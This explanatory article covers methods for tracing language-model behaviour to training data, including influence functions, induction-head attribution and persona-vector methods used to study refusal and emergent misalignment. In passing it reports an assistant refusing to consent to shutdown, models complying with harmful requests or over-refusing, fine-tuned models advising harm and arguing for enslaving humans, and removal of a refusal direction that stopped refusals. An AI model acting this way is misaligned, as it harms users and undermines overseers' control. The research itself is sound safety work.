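# Tracing training data to circuits or to decision policies in language models

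## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training data?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does. Its best-known tool, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on three of their uses in language model development: choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the documents behind a factual answer.

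Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, gave 11,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta trained to follow instructions. They labelled the replies and found that the model did not refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts and wrongly refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. One of the harmful prompts it answered asked for a story in which people with a certain genetic mutation appear as inferior. Tracing refusal to the training data means finding which training examples made the model refuse some harmful requests and answer others.

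The direct way to measure how a training example affects a model's behaviour is to remove the example, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a large training set would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect instead. They also have to define exactly what they want to trace, which is harder.

### Training, and what is inside the model

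A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numerical values, to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. Pretraining does this on a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set, often pairs of a prompt and a desired response. Even a small amount of safety data during fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses requests.

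When a trained model processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. An attention head is a component of a layer that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Researchers can describe what some heads do. An induction head, for example, completes repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Heads and neurons are both units, meaning single internal components. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, an induction head can depend on a previous-token head earlier in the network, which attends to the token just before the current one.

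A unit does not always correspond to a single concept, since one neuron may take part in several unrelated behaviours. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations in terms of many learned variables, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Habibi and colleagues trained one on layer 10 of the Llama model and obtained 12,288 features, with about 40 active per token. On the genetic-mutation prompt, one active feature was labelled "Stereotyping protected groups as inferior". Another language model wrote that label, so it is only approximate, but it suggests that the network represented what was wrong with the request and answered it anyway.

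A direction is a vector in the space of activations that represents a concept or trait. To get a direction for refusal, the same researchers subtracted the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They then intervened, meaning they deliberately changed the activations. The model refused none of 16 harmful test prompts when they removed the direction at layer 10, and refused 15 of 16 harmless ones when they added it.

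A decision policy is a rule that maps what the model represents about an input to what the model does. An example is "Refuse when the features for violence are strongly active, unless those for fiction are too." The term is broader here than in reinforcement learning. Researchers infer such a rule by fitting a simple model to the network's activations and outputs, rather than reading it directly from the parameters. The fitted model is a surrogate, which may imitate the network well or badly.

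### The influence function

If training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N examples, giving one example z a little extra weight ε moves the minimum. The influence function is a first-order estimate of how far.

At the old minimum, the slope of the average loss was zero. The extra weight adds a slope of ε times the gradient of the loss on z, and the parameters shift until the curvature of the average loss balances it. That makes the shift approximately −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), where L is the loss and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Few people want to read a shift in billions of parameters, so the last step converts it into a change in some measurable quantity f. By the chain rule:

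I(z, f) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The right-hand factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and its negative is the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ adjusts that push for the curvature of the average training loss. Where the loss curves sharply, the parameters move little, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Where it is flat, they move a long way. The left-hand factor, ∇f(θ), is the sensitivity of f to a small change in each parameter. The full product, including the minus sign, is the rate at which f changes as the weight on z increases. Multiplying this rate by 1/N estimates the effect of adding one more copy of z, and multiplying it by −1/N estimates the effect of removing one.

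Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)², and the training set is 100 numbers with an average of 5. Training gives θ = 5, and H = 1. For a new example z = 15, the gradient of the loss is 5 − 15 = −10. If f = θ, the influence is 10, so adding one copy of the example should raise θ by 10/100 = 0.1. The actual new average is 515/101 ≈ 5.099, a rise of 0.099.

When f is the loss on some output, a negative influence under this formula means that z lowered the loss and so helped the model produce that output. Many papers use the opposite sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means that removing the example would reduce the model's confidence in its prediction.

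Nobody can compute H for a large model, because it has one row and one column per parameter. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters, for which H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. H may also have no inverse, because large networks have many equally good solutions and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore substitute a related matrix that always has an inverse. They approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds each layer's curvature separately from two much smaller matrices, then corrects the scale along each axis. Multiplying the inverse by ∇f takes a lot of computation but happens only once per target. After that, scoring a training example requires only its gradient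 and a dot product.

With these substitutions, the number now describes the effect of z close to the final parameters. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss abrupt events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. This limits its use for tracing circuits and is one reason to check results by retraining on edited data.

### Choosing the target

The derivation works for any number f that depends on the parameters and has a gradient. This f is the attribution target, the quantity whose dependence on the training data a method measures. Four kinds of target matter for comparing circuits with decisions.

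The most common target is the loss on one output. For the Llama case, f would be the loss on the model's story about the genetic mutation. Grosse and colleagues used this kind of target on a reply in which an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, all of the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings of words with the reply but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences shared few words with the reply but had related themes, such as a scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

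Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, object to using a single output as the target. A behaviour such as refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) can be worded in many ways, and no single output represents them all. Scores for one output also tend to favour training examples that merely look like it. The shutdown case supports the second objection for the small model, but much less for the large one. The first objection applies at any scale, because the loss is still measured on only one story.

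*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaces the loss on an output with a measure, f, of how well a particular component performs its known function. For a previous-token head, f is the average share of attention the head gives to the preceding token in sequences of random tokens. The method also restricts the gradients and H to that head's parameters. Training text with a high influence score strengthens the head, whatever the model writes. To use this method on the Llama case, a researcher would first have to know which component to measure.

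Kowal and colleagues propose tracing activity along a direction, so f is the dot product of a direction v with the activations at one layer while the model reads a test input. With the refusal direction as v and the genetic-mutation prompt as input, the scores would rank training examples by how much they raise or lower the refusal signal on that prompt. The researcher chooses the concept beforehand and does not need to know the circuit. The scores still depend on the test input, because the same parameter change moves the activations differently on different prompts.

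Habibi and colleagues trace training data to the weights of a fitted policy. The policy is a linear rule that uses 75 sparse autoencoder features to predict the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't". Their method estimates how one training pair would shift the rule's 75 weights, one per feature. They then take the dot product of this shift with the existing weights to get a single score. A positive score means that the pair pushes the policy further in the direction it already had.

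They leave H⁻¹ out of the formula above and simulate a single gradient step on the training pair. For a plain gradient step, this is equivalent, to first order, to replacing H with the identity matrix, as if the rest of the training data resisted every change in the parameters equally. Kowal and colleagues make the same replacement to derive a version of their own method that needs less computation, and they note that the replacement has had mixed results in earlier work.

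The four targets can rank the same training data differently because ∇f changes with the target, while the factor for the training example, ∇L(z, θ), stays the same. If an example's gradient, after the adjustment for curvature, is orthogonal to ∇f, the example scores zero on that target, even if it strongly affects another. So answering the question about the Llama model requires specifying f first.

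The answer also depends on which examples are candidates. Grosse and colleagues searched part of the pretraining text, although the assistant whose reply they studied had also been fine-tuned. Habibi and colleagues scored 200 fine-tuning pairs they had assembled for the experiment, not the data on which Meta trained the model. Their scores therefore describe how further training on those pairs would change the refusal policy, and cannot identify the examples that gave the model its 37.3%.

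The training examples a study identifies also depend on its estimation method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families on five tasks and seven models. The families use gradients, the model's internal states, similarity according to a separate embedding model, and word overlap. Methods within a family agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Agreement between families was low and varied by task, but it was stable across models. Jiao and colleagues likewise found no method that was best on every task. So when two studies with different targets identify different training examples, the difference in targets is only one possible explanation.

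### Two ends of the same problem

The choice between these targets goes back to a contrast that Anthropic drew in 2023 between bottom-up and top-down research. Bottom-up research works out in detail what a circuit computes. It gives precise results, but usually on small, simplified models, and explaining a large model's behaviour this way would mean reverse-engineering billions of parameters. Top-down research starts with behaviour and works inward. It can study large models directly, but an output alone is weak evidence about its cause, because memorisation and problem-solving can produce the same text. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic presented influence functions as a way to strengthen the top-down approach. Influential training sequences that nearly repeat the output suggest copying, while sequences that share only a theme with it suggest something more abstract.

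In its blog post on the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic expressed the hope that "the two approaches should meet in the middle". Influence functions can divide a score among a network's layers, and in these experiments the middle layers captured more abstract patterns while the top and bottom layers were more closely tied to the wording. Anthropic suggested that localising influence in this way could eventually connect the two approaches by showing which neurons and circuits produce a given pattern of generalisation.

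The two methods of 2026 approach that middle from opposite sides. Chen and colleagues start with attention heads whose function was already known and look for the pretraining text that produced them. Habibi and colleagues start with refusal. They argue that nobody knows the circuit for harmful compliance or sycophancy in advance, so a method that needs one cannot be applied. Their method avoids this requirement, but the policy it fits is a less certain object, because it does not capture the effect of a training pair that changes refusal through something other than the 75 chosen features.

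Training data is also hard to trace to a single circuit component. Chen and colleagues found that the training text that strengthens one induction head also strengthens others, and they distinguish the mechanism from the particular units that implement it. A score for a single head may therefore reflect a computation that the network carries out in several places. The two approaches have not yet been combined. Chen and colleagues retrained models of 14 to 160 million parameters during pretraining, while Habibi and colleagues studied the fine-tuning of a model of about 3 billion parameters, with a different behaviour and different data.

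## How is training data traced to a circuit?

The main test case for Mechanistic Data Attribution is the induction head, a component whose function researchers already understand in detail.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a model that treats each word as one token has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token before it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came just before. An induction head in a later layer then operates at the second "cat". It attends to the position of "sat", because the record there matches the current token, and raises the logit of "sat" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). Once "sat" is in the text, the same operation gives "on", and so on to "mat".

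*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and raises that token's logit. Because the sequence is random, the model cannot have memorised it and can only use the context to predict the repeat. The paper also found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, at the same time as a visible bump in the loss curve. They do not form in single-layer models because they depend on a head in an earlier layer.

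### The method, step by step

Chen and colleagues first locate the induction head. At each saved checkpoint, they take a sequence of 8 to 20 random tokens, repeat it once, and measure how much attention each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. The average over 100 sequences is the head's prefix-matching score. Early in training, the score is near 0.1. In their smallest model, which has 14 million parameters and 24 heads, the chosen head's score rises to between 0.4 and 0.5 over roughly steps 1,000 to 2,000. Scoring the whole training corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored only the sequences the model saw in that window, all 1,024,000 of them.

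They then isolate the head's four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices determine what it copies from there and how it passes the result on. An induction head needs all four, but a previous-token head only has to attend to the right position, so they keep only its query and key matrices.

The third step is to define the probe, the measure of the head's function that serves as the attribution target. For an induction head, the probe is computed on repeated random sequences. It sums the head's direct contributions to the logit of the correct next token at every position where the current token has appeared before. This measures both attending and copying, while the prefix-matching score measures only attending. When Chen and colleagues tried a probe based only on attention, the training text it selected had a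 weaker effect on the head.

The last step is to calculate influence within the head's own parameters. The query and key weights multiply each other to produce the attention pattern, so the method treats them as one block and keeps their interaction in the curvature estimate. The value and output matrices each have their own block, and the final score is the sum over the three blocks. Limiting the calculation to one head reduces the compute needed. Tracing one head took 11.6 GPU-hours in the 14-million-parameter model and 384 in a 7-billion-parameter model.

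### Testing the scores by retraining

Influence scores are estimates, so Chen and colleagues checked them by retraining models on edited data. They used the four smallest models in Pythia, a suite of open models built for studying training, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Each run kept the official settings, random seeds and data order. In the deletion runs, they masked the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences, so the model processed those sequences but learned nothing from them. In the duplication runs, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step. They edited at most about a tenth of the sequences in the window, and control runs edited the same number of random sequences.

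Deletion delayed or suppressed the head, duplication made it form sooner, and the random edits had almost no effect. This held for induction heads and previous-token heads at all four model sizes. In the duplication runs on the two larger models, the induction score also dropped early on. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to faster development, since an ordinary induction head's score also fluctuates after it peaks.

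They also tested two less interesting explanations. The first was that the edits changed where the head attends, which the prefix-matching score records, without changing its effect on the model's predictions. To check, they set the head's output to zero and measured how far the logit of the correct token fell. This drop ranked the edited runs in the same order as the prefix-matching score. The second was that the method merely finds text with short repeats, which a simple search could do. They built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for domain and entropy (how unpredictable the text is), and inserted that instead. It worked less well than the sequences the method had chosen, so something beyond short repeats makes those sequences effective, though the comparison does not identify what.

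### What the influential text looks like

The top sequences for the 14-million-parameter model are full of repetition, and much of the text is not prose. One is an XML settings file that lists colours, each as a key followed by a long block of encoded characters, most of which recur in the next block. Others are PHP code, LaTeX, database rows, and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg". People who clean training data might well discard some of this as noise.

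The pattern fits an independent hypothesis in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) that induction heads need repeated bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. The paper distinguishes two properties of a text. Frequency is the fraction of tokens that have appeared earlier in the context, and reliability is the fraction of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C A B D, two of the six tokens are repeats, the second A and the second B, so the frequency is 1/3. The second A is followed by B again, so copying would have worked, but the second B is followed by D instead of C, so copying would have failed. The reliability is therefore 1/2. An XML file made of near-identical blocks should score high on both.

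Influence scores follow a power law, and the top 10% of sequences account for up to half of the total influence. Some sequences have negative scores, which means training on them should weaken the head, but the positive scores add up to considerably more, so the net effect of the training data favours the head.

The same data also affects several heads. In the 14-million-parameter model, the sequences that scored highest for one induction head overlapped heavily with those for two other induction heads, and much less with those for three heads of other kinds. The top 100,000 sequences for one induction head scored about ten times higher on induction heads than on most other heads. Deleting or duplicating the sequences chosen for one head also changed the others. In the 160-million-parameter model, the edits weakened some heads, one of them by 0.26 in score, while others grew stronger, as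 if the function had shifted between heads. This suggests that several circuits can carry out the same mechanism.

### How much depends on the selected data

The high-influence sequences changed how soon a head formed but had little effect on whether it formed. Heads in the deletion runs eventually reached scores comparable to those in the duplication runs. Chen and colleagues describe the sequences as necessary for the circuit's development, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

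Chen and colleagues also found that high-influence sequences occur at a steady rate throughout the window, although the head's score rises steeply within it, so no burst of special text sets off the rise. To check this, they replaced the high-influence sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training. The replacements worked wherever they came from, and did better than random ones by more than three standard errors. They also masked a random 95% of the sequences in the window, and the induction score still rose appreciably. They conclude that the head forms once the model has accumulated enough training signal, and that high-influence text carries more of this signal per sequence.

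Tokens that reward copying are abundant in training data. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on the Pile, a large public collection of text also used to train Pythia. For one version, called HAPAX, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of all tokens. If almost a third of the tokens reward copying, removing a tenth of the sequences leaves most of that reward in place, even if those sequences reward copying the most.

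When HAPAX made the signal scarce, the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% below that of an ordinary model at the end of training, and its induction heads were fewer and weaker. Masking the same number of tokens at random did not have this effect. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% with random masking and 13.3% with HAPAX. So training data does control this circuit, but through a very large number of tokens scattered across the corpus, and a ranked list of sequences captures only part of that control.

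### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of the same text. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a more negative number means the model gains more from context. They hypothesised that induction heads produce most in-context learning. Disabling these heads gave direct evidence for this in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

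The edited training runs make it possible to test this during training. Chen and colleagues computed a nearly identical score on Wikipedia text. In-context learning got worse when they deleted the induction data and better when they duplicated it, and the strength of the heads changed in the same direction. They call this direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis but acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. For example, editing a tenth of the text also changes what else the model learns from it, and some of that may help with long contexts.

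A more serious difficulty is that the loss-difference score seems to partly measure copying. Şahin and colleagues distinguish tasks whose answer appears in the prompt, so that the model can copy it, from abstractive tasks, whose answer does not, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". On 34 abstractive tasks, HAPAX averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the correct answer, so that the model could not copy it by luck, HAPAX did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Yet on the loss-difference measure, the ordinary model improved suddenly and HAPAX seemed to get worse. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed the measure only at positions where copying cannot help, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly.

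Chen and colleagues' data edits therefore probably changed the copying part of in-context learning. The result is still causal and useful, but it gives little reason to think that induction data builds the ability to infer a new task from examples. HAPAX also has weaknesses. Its main results come from one random seed, its models kept some induction heads, and accuracy near 20% leaves a lot of room for other explanations.

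### Making the data artificially

To test whether structure is what matters, Chen and colleagues generated synthetic training text with the same structure. They had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, extract templates from the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences for the 14-million-parameter model, ignoring subject matter. This gave about 900 distinct patterns, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a short program for each one to generate new text. Chen and colleagues then inserted 10,000 to 100,000 of these sequences into the training data, depending on the model being trained, shortly before or during the period when the heads formed.

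| Model size (parameters) | Gain in induction score | Score with synthetic data | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 12% | 0.485 | 0.432 |
| 31 million | 11% | 0.523 | 0.472 |
| 70 million | 16% | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| 160 million | 10% | 0.558 | 0.508 |
| 160 million, with patterns from that model itself | 3% | 0.521 | 0.508 |

The scores were measured at the end of the training interval, when the heads had only just formed. Because edited and unedited runs converge later, the gain is best read as an early lead. On two measures of general performance, loss on Wikipedia text and recall of facts, the three models tested stayed close to the baseline.

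The last row is surprising because patterns from the smallest model helped the largest model more than the largest model's own patterns did. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the same structures drive induction heads at every scale, so developers could use a small model to search for useful data. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one comparison between two models that are both tiny by current standards.

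In the 14-million-parameter model, synthetic text worked better than natural high-influence text with 12,500 or 25,000 inserted sequences, but worse with 100,000. The paper suggests that the templates run out of variety. Natural text worked better when spread over 500 steps than when inserted all at once, while the better schedule for synthetic text depended on the amount.

### What the scores leave out

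Habibi and colleagues object that the method needs a known unit to start from, and that it identifies influential examples without doing much to explain what those examples have in common. The second objection is only partly fair, because the 900 templates are an attempt at such an explanation. However, a language model produced the templates, and the evidence for them is the modest gain in the table.

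The scores also cover only direct effects on the chosen head. Text that strengthens a previous-token head should also help the induction head that relies on it, but an influence score confined to the induction head's parameters doesn't capture this effect. Chen and colleagues decided against adding up influence along the whole path because the sum could not separate the effect on the earlier head from the effect that reaches the probe through the later one. They instead traced one head at a time, including previous-token heads, but nobody has yet combined the scores for the two kinds of head into an account of the whole circuit.

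For larger models, the only evidence is examples. Chen and colleagues applied the method to two OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and read the top-scoring text without retraining, which would have taken too much compute. The sequences look more abstract than those for Pythia. They include tables that pair months with numbers, lists of search phrases built on one template, and alphabetical runs of words such as "embassy embattled embedded embedding". Bigger models may learn copying from looser kinds of repetition, or the method may work less well on them and return results that are partly noise. Reading examples cannot show which explanation is right. It also cannot show how well the method worked in a preliminary trial on sparse autoencoder features in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, where it retrieved LaTeX for one feature and text with many line breaks for another.

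### Influence that changes during training

Every score so far describes one window of training, so it doesn't measure whether the same text would matter earlier or later. For neural networks in general, timing seems able to reverse an example's effect. Lee, Smith and colleagues argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that a single influence score per example is misleading when a model learns in stages.

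The Bayesian influence function is an alternative to the classical one. It is estimated by sampling many slightly different parameter settings around a given checkpoint, using gradient steps with added noise. The influence of a training example on a test example is the negative covariance of their losses across these samples. If the two losses tend to fall together, the influence is negative, and giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss. The calculation does not require inverting the Hessian and works at any point in training.

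The covariance also shows why the sign can change. Suppose a model is passing from one way of solving its task, U, to another, V, and the samples fall partly in each. The covariance then has two parts. One is the average covariance within U and within V. The other is

π_U π_V (μ_i,U − μ_i,V)(μ_j,U − μ_j,V),

where π_U and π_V are the shares of samples in each solution and μ_i,U is the average loss on example i under solution U. If moving from U to V lowers the loss on both examples, the product is positive, and the examples help each other. If it lowers one loss and raises the other, the product is negative and they interfere. The term is largest when the samples split evenly, since π_U π_V then reaches its maximum of 1/4. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and most sharply for the examples on which the two solutions disagree.

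Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the features of eight items, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, training on the dog helped the network learn the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network was separating mammals from birds, training on the dog made the sparrow harder to learn. To check this, they retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses at every point in training. The differences in loss followed the same pattern as the influence scores, and so did an analytic derivation. The match with retraining looks a little better than it should, because they displayed the sampling settings that agreed best with it, but the analytic result does not depend on those settings. They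 also removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different times. The effect on the cat was greatest around epoch 6,000, where the influence score also peaked.

Their language-model test was observational and used the 14-million-parameter Pythia. They sorted tokens into classes by their role in the text, such as opening brackets, closing brackets, parts of words and tokens that complete a repeated pattern, and tracked the average influence between classes across checkpoints. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training but soon began to interfere. Influence among repeated-pattern tokens began to rise at about step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined, which matches what earlier work found for the induction circuit in these models.

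To test causation, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times from the same starting point. In each run, they gave repeated-pattern tokens four times their normal weight for 500 steps, at a different time in training. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, made them form earlier, as early as step 5,000. Extra weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference, and even earlier extra weight delayed the heads or stopped them from forming stably.

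This is compatible with the finding that high-influence sequences work equally well whichever part of training they come from, because the two experiments varied different things. Chen and colleagues moved text from several periods into the same 100 steps, when the head was already forming, and showed that high-influence text from different periods is interchangeable. Lee and colleagues kept the type of token fixed and found that it mattered when the model received the extra training. Developers who wanted to speed up a circuit would therefore have to know when the model is ready for the data. Lee and colleagues also point out that if an example helps at one stage and harms at another, the two effects could cancel in methods that add up influence over a whole training run, leaving the example with a score near zero.

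Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, study the same circuit by choosing the internal change they want and solving for the data that would produce it. They estimate a matrix χ that records how much a measure of each component would shift if each token in the data counted slightly more. For small changes, the shift in these measures is dμ = χ dh, where dh is the change in the tokens' weights, so the smallest reweighting that achieves a desired shift is dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. In a model of 3 million parameters, one of the strongest patterns in χ links tokens that repeat earlier text to the induction circuit. Giving those tokens more weight made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less delayed or prevented it, which deleting whole sequences in the Pythia experiments did not do.

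## How is training data traced to a broad trait?

Researchers do not know which components make a model sycophantic, so a developer tracing the trait to training data cannot measure a specific component, as they could with an induction head. The developer can instead build a direction for sycophancy, as Habibi and colleagues did for refusal, and use it as the attribution target.

### Building the direction

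The best-known directions of this kind are persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Persona Matters* (2026) builds them for seven traits. It starts with pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions for a whole conversation), one encouraging the trait and one eliciting its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. A second model scores the replies, and only those with at least 50 out of 100 for both coherence and trait expression are kept. The researchers run these replies through the model, record the activations at each layer, and subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait, which gives one vector per layer.

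Researchers also have to choose which layer's direction to use. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) adds the candidate direction from each layer to the activations and keeps the layer where this changes the model's output most while the text stays coherent.

The standard procedure cannot extract a direction for some traits, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), although a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model can serve instead. The opposite of a trait also may not lie in the opposite direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 copies of one 8-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned towards a different trait, by how far fine-tuning shifted their activations on neutral prompts. About half the size of each shift came from a drift common to all the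 copies. With that drift removed, the shifts for opposite traits, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs. These shifts are not persona vectors, but the result is a reason not to take a very low score for "evil" as a sign that a training example teaches kindness.

### From the influence function to a dot product

Let v be the trait direction at one layer, and a(x) the model's activations at that layer while it reads a text x. The target in Concept Influence is then f = v · a(x_test). Putting this f into the influence function and applying the chain rule to both gradients gives

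I(z, v) = −vᵀ J_test H⁻¹ J_trainᵀ g

Here g is the gradient of the training loss on z with respect to the activations at the chosen layer, so −g is the change in those activations that would most quickly make the training response more likely. J_train and J_test hold the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, on the training example and on the test text. Read from right to left, the formula converts −g into a change in the parameters, corrects it for curvature, computes the resulting change in the activations on the test text, and measures how much of that change lies along v.

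Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's own replies as test texts. They average the gradients of the five replies that a judge model rated highest for the trait. They then simplify the formula in stages, discarding something at each stage.

Replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix discards the curvature and leaves −vᵀ M g, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ. M measures how much a change that training makes to the activations on one text carries over to another. Replacing M with the identity as well leaves −v · g, which doesn't depend on the test text. This amounts to assuming that training changes the activations on every other text exactly as it does on the training example.

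Computing g still takes a backward pass through the network. Kowal and colleagues avoid it by comparing two responses to the training prompt x: the response y in the training data, and the response y′ that the model already gives. Training pushes the model from y′ towards y, so the difference between the activations on the two should point roughly the same way as −g. This is a plausible substitution rather than another step of algebra. The result is the projection difference, which the persona-vectors paper had already used:

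v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The published derivation drops the influence function's minus sign early on, but this last step gives the right direction only if the minus sign is kept.

The vector filter also drops y′, leaving v · a(x, y). The model no longer has to write its own reply to every training prompt, but the score doesn't show whether a response would teach the model something or is one it would have given anyway. For example, if the training response measures 3.0 along v and the model's own reply measures 2.9 in one example, and the values are 2.0 and 0 in another, the vector filter ranks the first example higher. The projection difference is 0.1 for the first and 2.0 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

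### Emergent misalignment as a test case

To test these methods, researchers need a trait that training reliably produces but the training data does not openly display, such as emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this trait in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and argued for enslaving humans in conversations unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice in any of several subjects, but not after fine-tuning on good advice in the same subjects. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

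Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how common the effect is in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of open-ended questions. After fine-tuning on sound advice, the rate was never above 0.42%.

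Their experiments also suggest that directions control the trait. They found sparse autoencoder features that had become more active after harmful fine-tuning, and added them to the activations of models fine-tuned only on the sound advice. A feature linked to attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" mode raised the misalignment rate of Gemma 3 27B to 62%, higher than harmful fine-tuning had. About a fifth of the features they selected by meaning could induce misalignment, while random features almost never did. But the size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning did not predict how well it induced misalignment, so a large change along a direction is weak evidence that the direction controls the trait.

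Researchers still disagree about why training on narrow data has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effects differ by dataset. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice directly recommend harmful things. A single "evil" direction may therefore capture one kind of misalignment better than the other.

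### Retraining without the flagged examples

Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and grade-school math problems with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the mixtures, ranked every example with each attribution method, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, and trained again. A judge model then scored the retrained models from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

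Removing the top-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait, and training on them alone raised it. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues got an evil score of about 1 from training on the full mixture and about 10 from training on only the most influential 10% to 20% of the examples. A small part of a dataset can therefore have a much stronger effect when the rest is not there to dilute it.

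Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on both traits, but it beat the simpler methods less consistently. For sycophancy in the Qwen model, the projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice. The vector filter did well on the Llama model. Insecure code did not make that model misaligned, so there was no misalignment to trace.

The simpler methods performed worst on the mathematics data. In one of its wrong solutions, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solution doubles 48 instead of halving it, for a total of 144. Nothing in this text resembles evil, so its activations should have little to do with the evil direction, yet fine-tuning on such mistakes raised the evil score. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The projection difference did better but was less reliable than the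 gradient-based methods. Emergent misalignment depends on training in one area changing answers in another, such as when training on arithmetic changes answers about something else. The derivation suggests that the simpler methods miss this effect because replacing M with the identity removes the only part of the formula that describes it.

Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activate, to see what influential examples had in common. For a reply about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions highlighted groups such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence highlighted conspiracy theories, criminality and the history of slavery. They had predicted this difference between tracing a particular output and tracing a concept, though the comparison covers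 only one example. When they removed whole groups of examples and retrained, Concept Influence again controlled the evil trait better.

### Speed, and a real dataset

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference, 1,161 with influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence. The last two times exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. The vector filter and projection difference also need only the model from before fine-tuning, so developers can screen a dataset before training on it.

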